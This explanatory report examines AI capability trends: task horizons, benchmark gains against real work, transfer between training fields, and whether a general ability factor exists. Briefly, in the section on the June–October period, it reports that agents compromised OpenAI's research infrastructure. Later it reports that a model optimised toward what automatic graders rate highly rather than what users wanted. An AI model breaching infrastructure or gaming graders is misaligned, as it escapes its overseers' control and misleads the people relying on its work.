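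OpenAI's results on longer tasks, by contrast, suggest that the horizon on real work is growing about as fast as METR's benchmark horizons. Between March and October, success on two- to four-hour tasks rose from 23% to 46%, an increase of 1.05 in the log-odds. If the log-odds fall by 0.6 with each doubling of task length, the horizon doubled about 1.7 times in seven months, or once every four months or so. If success falls more slowly with length on real tasks than on METR's, the same rise would mean even faster growth.

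Both findings could be correct. An 80% horizon depends on short tasks, where many of the remaining failures may come from vague requests and broken tools. A better model can do little about those, so the 80% horizon may barely move while success on longer tasks doubles. The 80% horizon is more useful to someone who needs a dependable agent, but the success rate on long tasks is better evidence of whether the models have improved.

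The period from June to October is also short. At one doubling every 4.3 months, the horizon should have grown only about 1.9-fold in those four months, so modest errors in the estimate for either month could hide most of the growth. OpenAI also tightened security during this period. In July, after discovering that agents had compromised its research infrastructure, it temporarily shut down the container service it used for training, then restored it with more restrictions. From August it allowed GPT-6 Astra to run only in research environments with higher security. These restrictions could have made agents fail more often, though OpenAI doesn't report that they did.

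A changing mix of requests could also hide progress. OpenAI says its researchers increasingly delegate longer, higher-level tasks. If October's four-hour tasks were less routine than March's, the rise from 23% to 46% understates the improvement.

### Comparing the pace with benchmarks

Converting scores to log-odds gives a rough comparison between the speed of improvement on real work and on tests:

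| Measure | Kind of task | Success rate | Period | Log-odds gained per month |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Remote Labor Index | Paid freelance projects | 2.5% to 16.1% | 8 months | 0.25 |
| OpenAI's two- to four-hour tasks | Requests from researchers | 23% to 46% | 7 months | 0.15 |
| SWE-bench Verified | Software repairs | 76.3% to 95% | 7 months | 0.25 |
| Terminal-Bench 4.0 | Technical jobs in a terminal | 44.5% to 67.6% | 5 months | 0.19 |

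The two measures of real work improved at about the same pace as the two benchmarks. This fits the constant gap Kwa predicted better than a large and growing gap.

This evidence is weak, though. The comparison assumes that all four curves are equally steep, and nobody has estimated the steepness for the freelance projects or for OpenAI's requests. The pace on the Remote Labor Index also depends heavily on one model, Fable 5. With Claude Opus 4.8 in its place, the gain would be 0.16 a month. A twofold difference in trend could easily go unnoticed in data like these, and it would matter a great deal over several years.

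Epoch AI's own tasks could eventually provide better evidence, because people who know the work grade them. Epoch would need to use the same tasks, rubrics and graders in every round, and report each model's average score as well as whether it met the standard.

### Why competence gets lost

Ho blamed the gap between benchmark horizons and useful work on the narrow choice of domains, the high reliability that real jobs demand, and missing context. He illustrated the last of these with his own inbox. A model can write a plausible reply faster than any person, but it needs to know what was said in a conversation to answer a follow-up message, and what the recipient wants in order to answer a job enquiry. Giving it access to a calendar would be easy. Giving it a record of every conversation in the office would raise privacy and security problems, and people would have to get used to it.

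Epoch AI tried to reduce this disadvantage by giving each model the context a new hire would get, but the models still fell short, so missing information doesn't fully explain the gap. It found that the leading closed models, whose developers don't release the weights, did best on well-defined tasks such as coding and data analysis, and worse when they had to design informative experiments or interpret the results. Open-weight models struggled even on the well-defined tasks. METR similarly found that models lagged behind people on judgment when rating arguments.

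Professional benchmarks often spell out the task, so the model doesn't have to judge what is needed. In Harvey LAB-AA, a test of legal work, the model has to find the relevant facts in several documents and apply them, but every assignment comes with a detailed brief. The scoring is strict about material errors, such as an invented citation, which bring the main score to zero. IBTimes UK reports OpenAI's claim that GPT-6.2 Astra passes more than twice as often as Claude Fable 5.2. But a lawyer's client may not know which question to ask, and the test doesn't measure whether the model could work that out.

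Most of the user reactions to GPT-6.2 Astra collected in thezvi's *Astra 6.2’s Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* are negative, despite the model's high scores. thezvi finds that the model solves extremely hard problems and is very good at producing what an AI grader would rate highly, but often misjudges what the user wanted. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, acknowledged that the company had more work to do on making its new models "nice to work with". The reactions are anecdotes from the days after the release, and dissatisfied users may be more likely to post. Still, the reactions suggest how training for automatic graders could raise a model's scores more than its usefulness.

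Other anecdotes are much more favourable. One Useful Thing's *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI* describes how Claude Fable 5.2 turned a small USB keyboard into a game console from a single prompt. It worked out how to control the keys by reading the code of two existing apps, then wrote six games. When asked to start a business, it considered 22 ideas and chose a service that tells equipment sellers about public projects before bidding opens. It read public agendas from 201 local governments for the first issues. This was open-ended work without an answer key, and parts of it went very well. Whether the business makes money would be a better test of the model's judgment than the quality of its marketing plan.

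### More activity and finished work

Researchers at AI companies would presumably stop using agents that were useless outside benchmarks, but use at OpenAI has grown quickly. By mid-August, the median researcher used more than $600 worth of agent work a day, at the prices OpenAI charges customers. The research organisation ran 3.1 workdays of agent effort for every workday of human labour. Researchers also wrote more code, and experiments per active experimenter reached their highest level since tracking began in January 2025.

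These are mostly measures of activity. A workday of agent effort measures running time, much of which may go into failed attempts. More experiments don't necessarily mean more discoveries, and OpenAI's available computing power had also grown a lot, which would have allowed more experiments even without better agents. OpenAI expects the overall pace of research to rise more slowly than these figures, because the tasks that agents can't do take up a growing share of researchers' time. High-level planning still makes up only a tiny fraction of the text that agents produce.

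The decline in requests for help is stronger evidence. Posts in one of OpenAI's main technical support channels fell during 2026, and the company knows of no other human-run channel that took over the traffic. Fewer people came to the office hours where several teams helped colleagues with experiments, and one team stopped holding them. Researchers would have had reason to come back and ask a person if their problems remained unsolved, so agents were probably solving many of them.

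Agents can be useful well before they meet a professional standard, provided that checking their work is cheap. Suppose a job takes a person t hours and checking an agent's attempt takes c hours. If the attempt is good, the person is finished. If it isn't, the person does the whole job. Trying the agent first saves time on average only if its success rate is higher than

c / t

If a job takes four hours and checking the model's attempt takes one, the model must succeed more than 25% of the time to save time. At a success rate of 16%, the person would spend 4.4 hours on average instead of four, and at 46% only 3.2 hours. The same model can therefore save time on code with good automatic tests but waste it on a design that an expert has to inspect closely.

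Someone also has to check the work. In a 2025 survey of 1,150 US workers by the coaching platform BetterUp and a Stanford laboratory, 40% said they had received low-quality AI-generated work in the past month, which they or a colleague then had to redo. Jones reports that the organisations estimate the lost productivity at $900 per worker a year, or $9 million for a workforce of 10,000. The estimate relies on what workers reported and leaves out the time that AI saved. It still shows why counting drafts, code changes or experiments can overstate the benefit, since the person who produces more of them may be leaving others to check them.

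## Why scores rise together: general ability or broad training

Training a model in one field often improves it in related ones, so part of the joint rise in scores probably reflects shared ability. But the benefit is inconsistent, and some training makes models worse in other fields. Developers also train their models in many fields at once, which would raise all the scores together even if training in one field didn't help in any other. Nobody outside the AI companies can say how much shared ability and broad training each contribute in frontier models, because the companies keep their training data secret.

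### Two explanations for the same scores

In the essay that named "Claudiness", Burnham of Epoch AI describes two possible worlds. In the "deep" world, one underlying ability governs how well a model does on seemingly unrelated tasks. A developer can only improve the model by raising that ability, which makes it better at everything. In the "contingent" world, every ability needs its own work, and scores rise together because customers want models that can do many things and developers pay to improve each ability.

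AI has looked narrow at some times and general at others. AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go program, played better than any person but could do nothing else. Early large language models had only learned to predict the next word in web text, yet they beat specialised programs on many language tasks.

To see why a benchmark table can't separate the two worlds, suppose a developer trains a model in five fields, with one unit of work in each. A unit raises the score in its own field by 1 point and in every other field by t points, so each score rises by 1 + 4t. In the contingent world t is 0 and every score rises by 1 point. In the deep world t is 1 and every score rises by 5. Outsiders don't know how much work the developer did, so all they see in either case is five equal increases. The predictions differ only when the work is uneven:

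| Situation | Deep world | Contingent world |
|---|---|---|
| The developer works equally on all five fields | All scores rise equally | All scores rise equally |
| The developer works only on coding | All scores rise equally | Only coding rises |
| A new test covers something nobody trained for | It rises with the rest | It stays flat |

Both explanations may be partly right, and even weak transfer between fields can add up. With 40 fields and a t of 0.05, training that raises one field's score by 1 point also raises each of the others by 0.05. If these gains add, each field gains 1 point from its own training and almost 2 from training in the other 39.

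Burnham sees Claudiness as an example of uneven effort across domains, and as slight evidence for the contingent world, because Anthropic concentrated on agentic coding and its models did not excel at advanced mathematics. Anthropic's later lead on FrontierMath is consistent with either world, since its models' general ability may have caught up or the company may have started to invest in mathematics.

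### Training in one field and testing in another

Researchers can measure transfer directly by training a model in one field and testing it in others. Most recent experiments use reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts a problem, a program checks the answer, and training makes successful attempts more likely.

*Does Math Reasoning Improve General LLM Capabilities?* (Huan, Li and colleagues, 2025) and *Where and What to Reward?* (Yin, Fu and colleagues, 2026) found large gains in coding after training on mathematics alone. *Can One Domain Help Others?* (Li, Pan and colleagues, 2025) found that coding performance fell after such training. *Breaking Barriers* (Hu, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) also tested models on law, finance and medicine, and *Revisiting Reinforcement Learning for LLM Reasoning from A Cross-Domain Perspective* (Cheng, Hao and colleagues, 2025) trained models separately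 in six fields.

| Study | Model | Training | Gains in other fields | No gain, or a loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Huan and colleagues | Qwen3-14B-Base | Mathematics | LiveCodeBench 29.7% to 40.6%, GPQA Diamond 42.6% to 57.7% | Instruction following 69.2% to 70.0% |
| Yin and colleagues | Qwen3-4B-Base | 5,000 mathematics problems | HumanEval 58.5% to 82.9% | GPQA Diamond unchanged at 43.4% |
| Li and colleagues | Qwen2.5-7B-Base | 10,000 mathematics problems | Logic puzzles 9.1% to 24.1% | Coding average 67.5% to 60.6% |
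| Hu and colleagues | DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | 40,000 mathematics problems | Coding improved | Law, finance and medicine fell as a group, and the average outside mathematics fell 1.8 points |
| Cheng, Hao and colleagues | Qwen2.5, 7B and 32B | 3,000 problems from one field | Mathematics, code and science gained from other fields | Logic, program simulation and tables gained little |

#### Is it skill or answer format?

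The coding loss that Li and colleagues found is odd because the two tests behind the average moved in opposite directions. HumanEval rose from 70.1% to 82.0% and MBPP fell from 64.8% to 39.2%, though both ask for short programs. The MBPP prompts included three worked examples and the HumanEval prompts had none, so the format may have lowered the trained model's MBPP score. When Li and colleagues trained on a number game instead, the coding average fell to 29.6%. In a version of the model already trained to follow instructions, the same training lowered the average only from 72.9% to 70.5%. Much of the larger drop therefore probably came from how the version without instruction training presented its answers.

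Scores can also rise because a model learns to answer in the format a test accepts. A model fresh from pretraining, the initial stage of learning to predict text, may be able to solve a problem but fail to give the answer in that format. The model that Huan and colleagues used rose from 10.7% to 65.4% on a planning test after mathematics training, and some of that gain probably doesn't reflect better planning.

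Yin and colleagues checked whether better formatting explained the gain on a mathematics test. Reasoning errors fell from 26.6% of answers to 19.6%, while answers with correct reasoning but bad formatting fell only from 1.8% to 0.6%. Most of the gain in mathematics therefore came from better reasoning. They did not run this check on the 24-point gain in coding.

#### Bringing out what a model already knows

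Yin and colleagues also trained the same model on 5,000 ordinary chat requests. A second model, trained on human preferences, scored the replies without seeing any correct answers. Mathematics and coding scores rose almost as much as they had after training on mathematics problems, to 79.2% on MATH500 (compared with 79.8%) and 82.3% on HumanEval (compared with 82.9%).

If training on chat requests improves mathematics scores nearly as much as training on mathematics problems does, the problems can't have taught the model much new mathematics. Both kinds of training may have brought out abilities from pretraining. *Stabilizing Knowledge, Promoting Reasoning* (2025) supports this explanation. It found that training in mathematics and training in code helped each other, and that the gains were largest on problems the original model already solved fairly often. Cheng, Hao and colleagues suggest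 a similar reason for their results, since mathematics, code and science are common in pretraining data and the other three fields are rarer.

This complicates the test of Burnham's two worlds. A developer may have included both mathematics and code in the pretraining data. A little extra training in either could then bring out the model's ability in both, and the experiment would show strong transfer even though the developer had to supply data for each field.

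Mathematics training transferred less well to conversation. It raised the model's win rate on Arena-Hard, a test of open-ended replies, from 26.5% to 64.2%, but chat training raised the rate to 79.4%. Training on more questions with checkable answers did not make up for the lack of training on open-ended ones. General-Reasoner-4B, which other researchers trained on 46 times as many checkable questions, reached only 65.0%.

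#### When training makes a model worse elsewhere

In *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning*, Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3-14B-Base and Gemma-3-12B-IT on the same 48,000 mathematics problems. Both improved in mathematics, but on many other tests one improved and the other got worse. Gemma had already learned to follow instructions, so it had less to gain from learning how to answer. But the two models differ in many other ways, so this may not be the whole explanation.

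Their own explanation is that a model first chooses a strategy and then carries it out, and that reinforcement learning changes how often it chooses each one. In the limiting case of their theory, the trained model drops every strategy that training did not favour and keeps the others in their old proportions. Suppose a model uses strategy A 20% of the time, B 30% and C 50% on a new task. If mathematics training favoured A and B, the model will now use A 40% of the time and B 60%. Its success rate can then change even though it has learned nothing new about the task. Assuming it always carries out its chosen strategy correctly, its success rate doubles from 20% to 40% if only A works, and drops from 50% to zero if only C works.

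The solutions partly support this account. On 240 questions, the average number of different strategies per question fell from 3.24 to 2.66 after training. But 12.7% of the trained Qwen model's responses used a strategy that did not appear in any of the original model's 16 responses to the same question. Those strategies may be new, or the original model may use them so rarely that they did not show up in 16 attempts.

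The choice of training problems also affects whether scores rise together. Cheng, Hao and colleagues compared training on a full set of mathematics problems with training on a set of mostly hard ones. Training on the hard set led to a score 6.3 points higher on a mathematics contest but 9.2 points lower on HumanEval. The training method matters too. Huan and colleagues trained one copy of their model to imitate a larger model's worked solutions. It improved in mathematics and science, but its score for following instructions fell from 69.2% to 42.3%.

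Hu and colleagues looked for the same pattern in 18 published models. On average, reinforcement learning had raised scores by 2.9 points in the fields a model was trained in and lowered them by 3.2 points in other fields. Two models gained 25 and 30 points in their trained fields, and without them the average change there is slightly below zero. Their controlled experiment is better evidence, though its result varied by model. Mathematics training lowered the 1.5B model's average in other fields by 1.8 points but raised that of Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct by 1.4.

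The experiments suggest that neither general ability nor broad training alone explains why scores rise together. Skills often carry over between mathematics, code and puzzles. *REASONING GYM* (2025) reports that training a small model on games improved its algebra by 21.8%, although it remained poor at the games. There is much less evidence that training on mathematics improves professional knowledge.

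It is unclear how far this applies to frontier models. The experiments used models with at most 32 billion parameters, and each of Yin and colleagues' main runs took about three hours on eight processors. Most of the experiments also used Qwen models, which may be unusually easy to improve. Cheng, Hao and colleagues cite earlier work in which even random rewards raised Qwen's mathematics scores but had much weaker effects on other model families.

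### What developers pay for

According to Epoch AI, developers are investing heavily in specialised data, including reinforcement learning environments for particular industries. An environment is a set of simulated tasks with automatic scoring, such as a copy of an accounting program with books to reconcile. Burnham gives no amounts, but he considers this spending stronger evidence for the contingent world than Claudiness is. If getting better at mathematics also made a model better at accounting, a developer would have less reason to buy accounting tasks.

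As he acknowledges, good transfer would leave a developer with some reason to buy environments. A developer may get excellent transfer and still want the last few points in a profitable industry, so total spending would not settle the question. It would be more informative to compare industries for which a developer bought environments with similar ones for which it didn't, and see whether both improved.

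*From Passive Delegates to Strategic Negotiators* (2026) makes that comparison on a small scale, with a 4B model and six environments for social tasks. Training on one price-negotiation environment, Marketplace, raised the score there to 0.838 and the score on another price-negotiation environment from 0.318 to 0.502. But the average effect across all five other environments was about zero. If training on industry environments transfers as narrowly, developers will have to buy environments for each kind of work.

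Developers may be able to train a model on many fields without much conflict between them. When Cheng, Hao and colleagues combined the training data from all six of their fields, the model did about as well in each field as a model trained only on that field, and sometimes better. Training on every field at once is therefore workable, at least with six.

### Computing power as a common cause

Scores can also rise together because newer models use more training compute. Neural scaling laws describe how a model's ability to predict text improves along a smooth power-law curve as its size, data and compute grow in the right proportions. Web text contains proofs, programs and medical advice. As Kearns explains, a model that gets better at predicting that text also gets better at reproducing the results of many kinds of human thinking.

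In 2024, Ruan and colleagues used this regularity to predict models' scores on new tasks. Their method, observational scaling laws, reduces models' results on standard benchmarks to a few components. It then uses a scaling law to predict scores on the new task from those components instead of from model size.

Kearns found that the main component in this method, too, was largely a stand-in for the number of parameters. His alternative, which treats size as one influence on a model's capabilities and allows for measurement error in every score, predicted scores on held-out tasks more accurately. But those tasks came from the same collection, BIG-Bench Hard, which makes predicting their scores easier than predicting scores on an unfamiliar test. He also measured size rather than compute, and a small model trained for a long time can use as much compute as a large one.

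Krakauer (2026), in *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI*, corrected for release date instead, by subtracting a straight-line trend from the scores of 19 models on five tests. This reduced the first component's share of the variance from 90% to 77%. The correction does not remove differences between large and small models released in the same month, so some of the remaining 77% may still reflect size.

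Correcting for compute cannot show which of Burnham's two scenarios is true. Extra compute might raise one general ability, which then lifts every score, or it might strengthen hundreds of separate skills at the same time. In both cases, scores would correlate, and the correlation would shrink after the correction. To tell the two apart, researchers need to compare models trained with the same compute on different data, which is roughly what the transfer experiments do.

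The effect of compute also seems less uniform in reinforcement learning than in pretraining. Cheng, Huang and colleagues fitted curves to the early part of their training runs to predict later scores. The predictions were more reliable for some mixes of training problems and some test fields than for others.

### Why a general factor may mean something else in people

The argument over what a general factor means is much older than language models. In 1904 the psychologist Charles Spearman observed that people who do well on one mental test tend to do well on others. A first component typically explains 40% to 60% of the variance in people's scores. Krakauer distinguishes this well-established statistical pattern from the claim that a single mental capacity causes it, which psychologists still dispute.

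One rival account is Thomson's sampling theory, which dates from 1916. It holds that each test draws on many small skills and that scores correlate because the tests share some of them. Suppose there are 100 independent skills, all equally important, and each test uses 50 of them at random. Two tests will have 25 skills in common on average, so their scores will correlate at 25/50, or 0.5. With ten such tests, the first component explains

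(1 + 9 × 0.5) / 10 = 55%

of the variance. That is within the usual human range, although no general ability exists in this example. Another account, mutualism, holds that separate abilities come to correlate because they help one another develop.

Thomson's theory fits the transfer experiments better than either of Burnham's extremes does. Mathematics and coding problems both require a model to track intermediate results and work through cases, so practice at one should help with the other. Legal questions depend more on knowledge that mathematics problems don't supply.

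Krakauer also points out that models differ from human test-takers. Their scores agree across benchmarks partly because the sample mixes old and new models, as described earlier. Models also train on overlapping collections of web text, and developers work to raise their scores on known benchmarks. A first component that explains 90% of the variance is therefore not evidence that models have more general intelligence than people.

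Ilić and Gignac, who found a strong general factor in a study of 591 models, draw a similar distinction. Krakauer reports that they prefer the term "artificial general achievement", which suits abilities that come from learned material. They found little evidence of the kind of reasoning that people apply to unfamiliar problems. In people, the general factor also predicts job performance and educational success. Researchers would have to show separately that the factor in models predicts similar outcomes, and the top models on Epoch AI's index have not met the organization's own standard for employees.

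Krakauer also argues that the general factor is weakening as developers specialise. On four tests, the first component's share of the variance fell from 92% for models released between March 2023 and March 2024 to 64% for those released after September 2024. But the later figure comes from only four models, and the scores of four models on four unrelated tests would produce a first component of about 60% by chance. He calls the result suggestive, and the data don't support a stronger claim.

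### A test that could decide

Burnham proposes finding an uncontaminated benchmark that measures something unusual and checking whether its scores follow the general dimension. The test would be more convincing if researchers wrote down their predictions first.

Researchers might write 200 problems about repairing machines that don't exist, each with its own invented rules. They would have to keep the problems private and settle on them before running any model. Then they would use older models to fit the curve behind the Epoch Capabilities Index. Suppose models at 140 and 150 on the index scored 27% and 50% on the problems. The curve would then predict 73% for a new model at 160. A score near 73% would support a general ability, while a score near 50% would suggest that the progress on other tests had not carried over. With 200 problems, the standard error of a score is about 3.5 points,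 so the two outcomes would be easy to tell apart, though fitting the curve reliably would take several older models.

The new model might also score higher just because it reads long instructions more carefully. A version of the test with equally long rules but simple repairs would help detect this. One unusual test might happen to use skills that developers had trained for other reasons, so researchers would need perhaps ten very different tests.

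The hardest part is knowing which tasks are unusual for a model, because, as Burnham notes, nobody outside the companies knows what their models saw in training. Puzzles about imaginary machines seem strange to people, but a developer may have trained a model on thousands of similar ones. The same doubt applies to the rapid rise in scores on ARC-AGI-3.

Success on an unusual test is therefore hard to interpret, but failure is more informative. If older models score 27% and 50% and much stronger ones still score 50%, it is hard to argue that a single ability raises all scores, whatever the training data contained. However, published failures may be a biased sample, since Burnham suspects that benchmarks attract more attention when the top models do badly on them.

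An AI company could run a cleaner experiment by training two copies of a model with the same amount of compute, leaving one field out of the reinforcement learning for one copy, and comparing the two in that field. If the copy without that training did nearly as well, most of the improvement must have come from elsewhere. The comparison would not measure the effect of pretraining. Removing a field from pretraining data is much harder because mathematics and code are scattered throughout web text.

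The answer would also affect forecasts. In the contingent world, Burnham expects models to keep improving broadly as long as growth and investment pay for new data and compute in each field. If money ran short, models would stop improving in the fields that developers stopped funding. In the deep world, models would keep improving in those fields as long as developers could raise general ability by any means.
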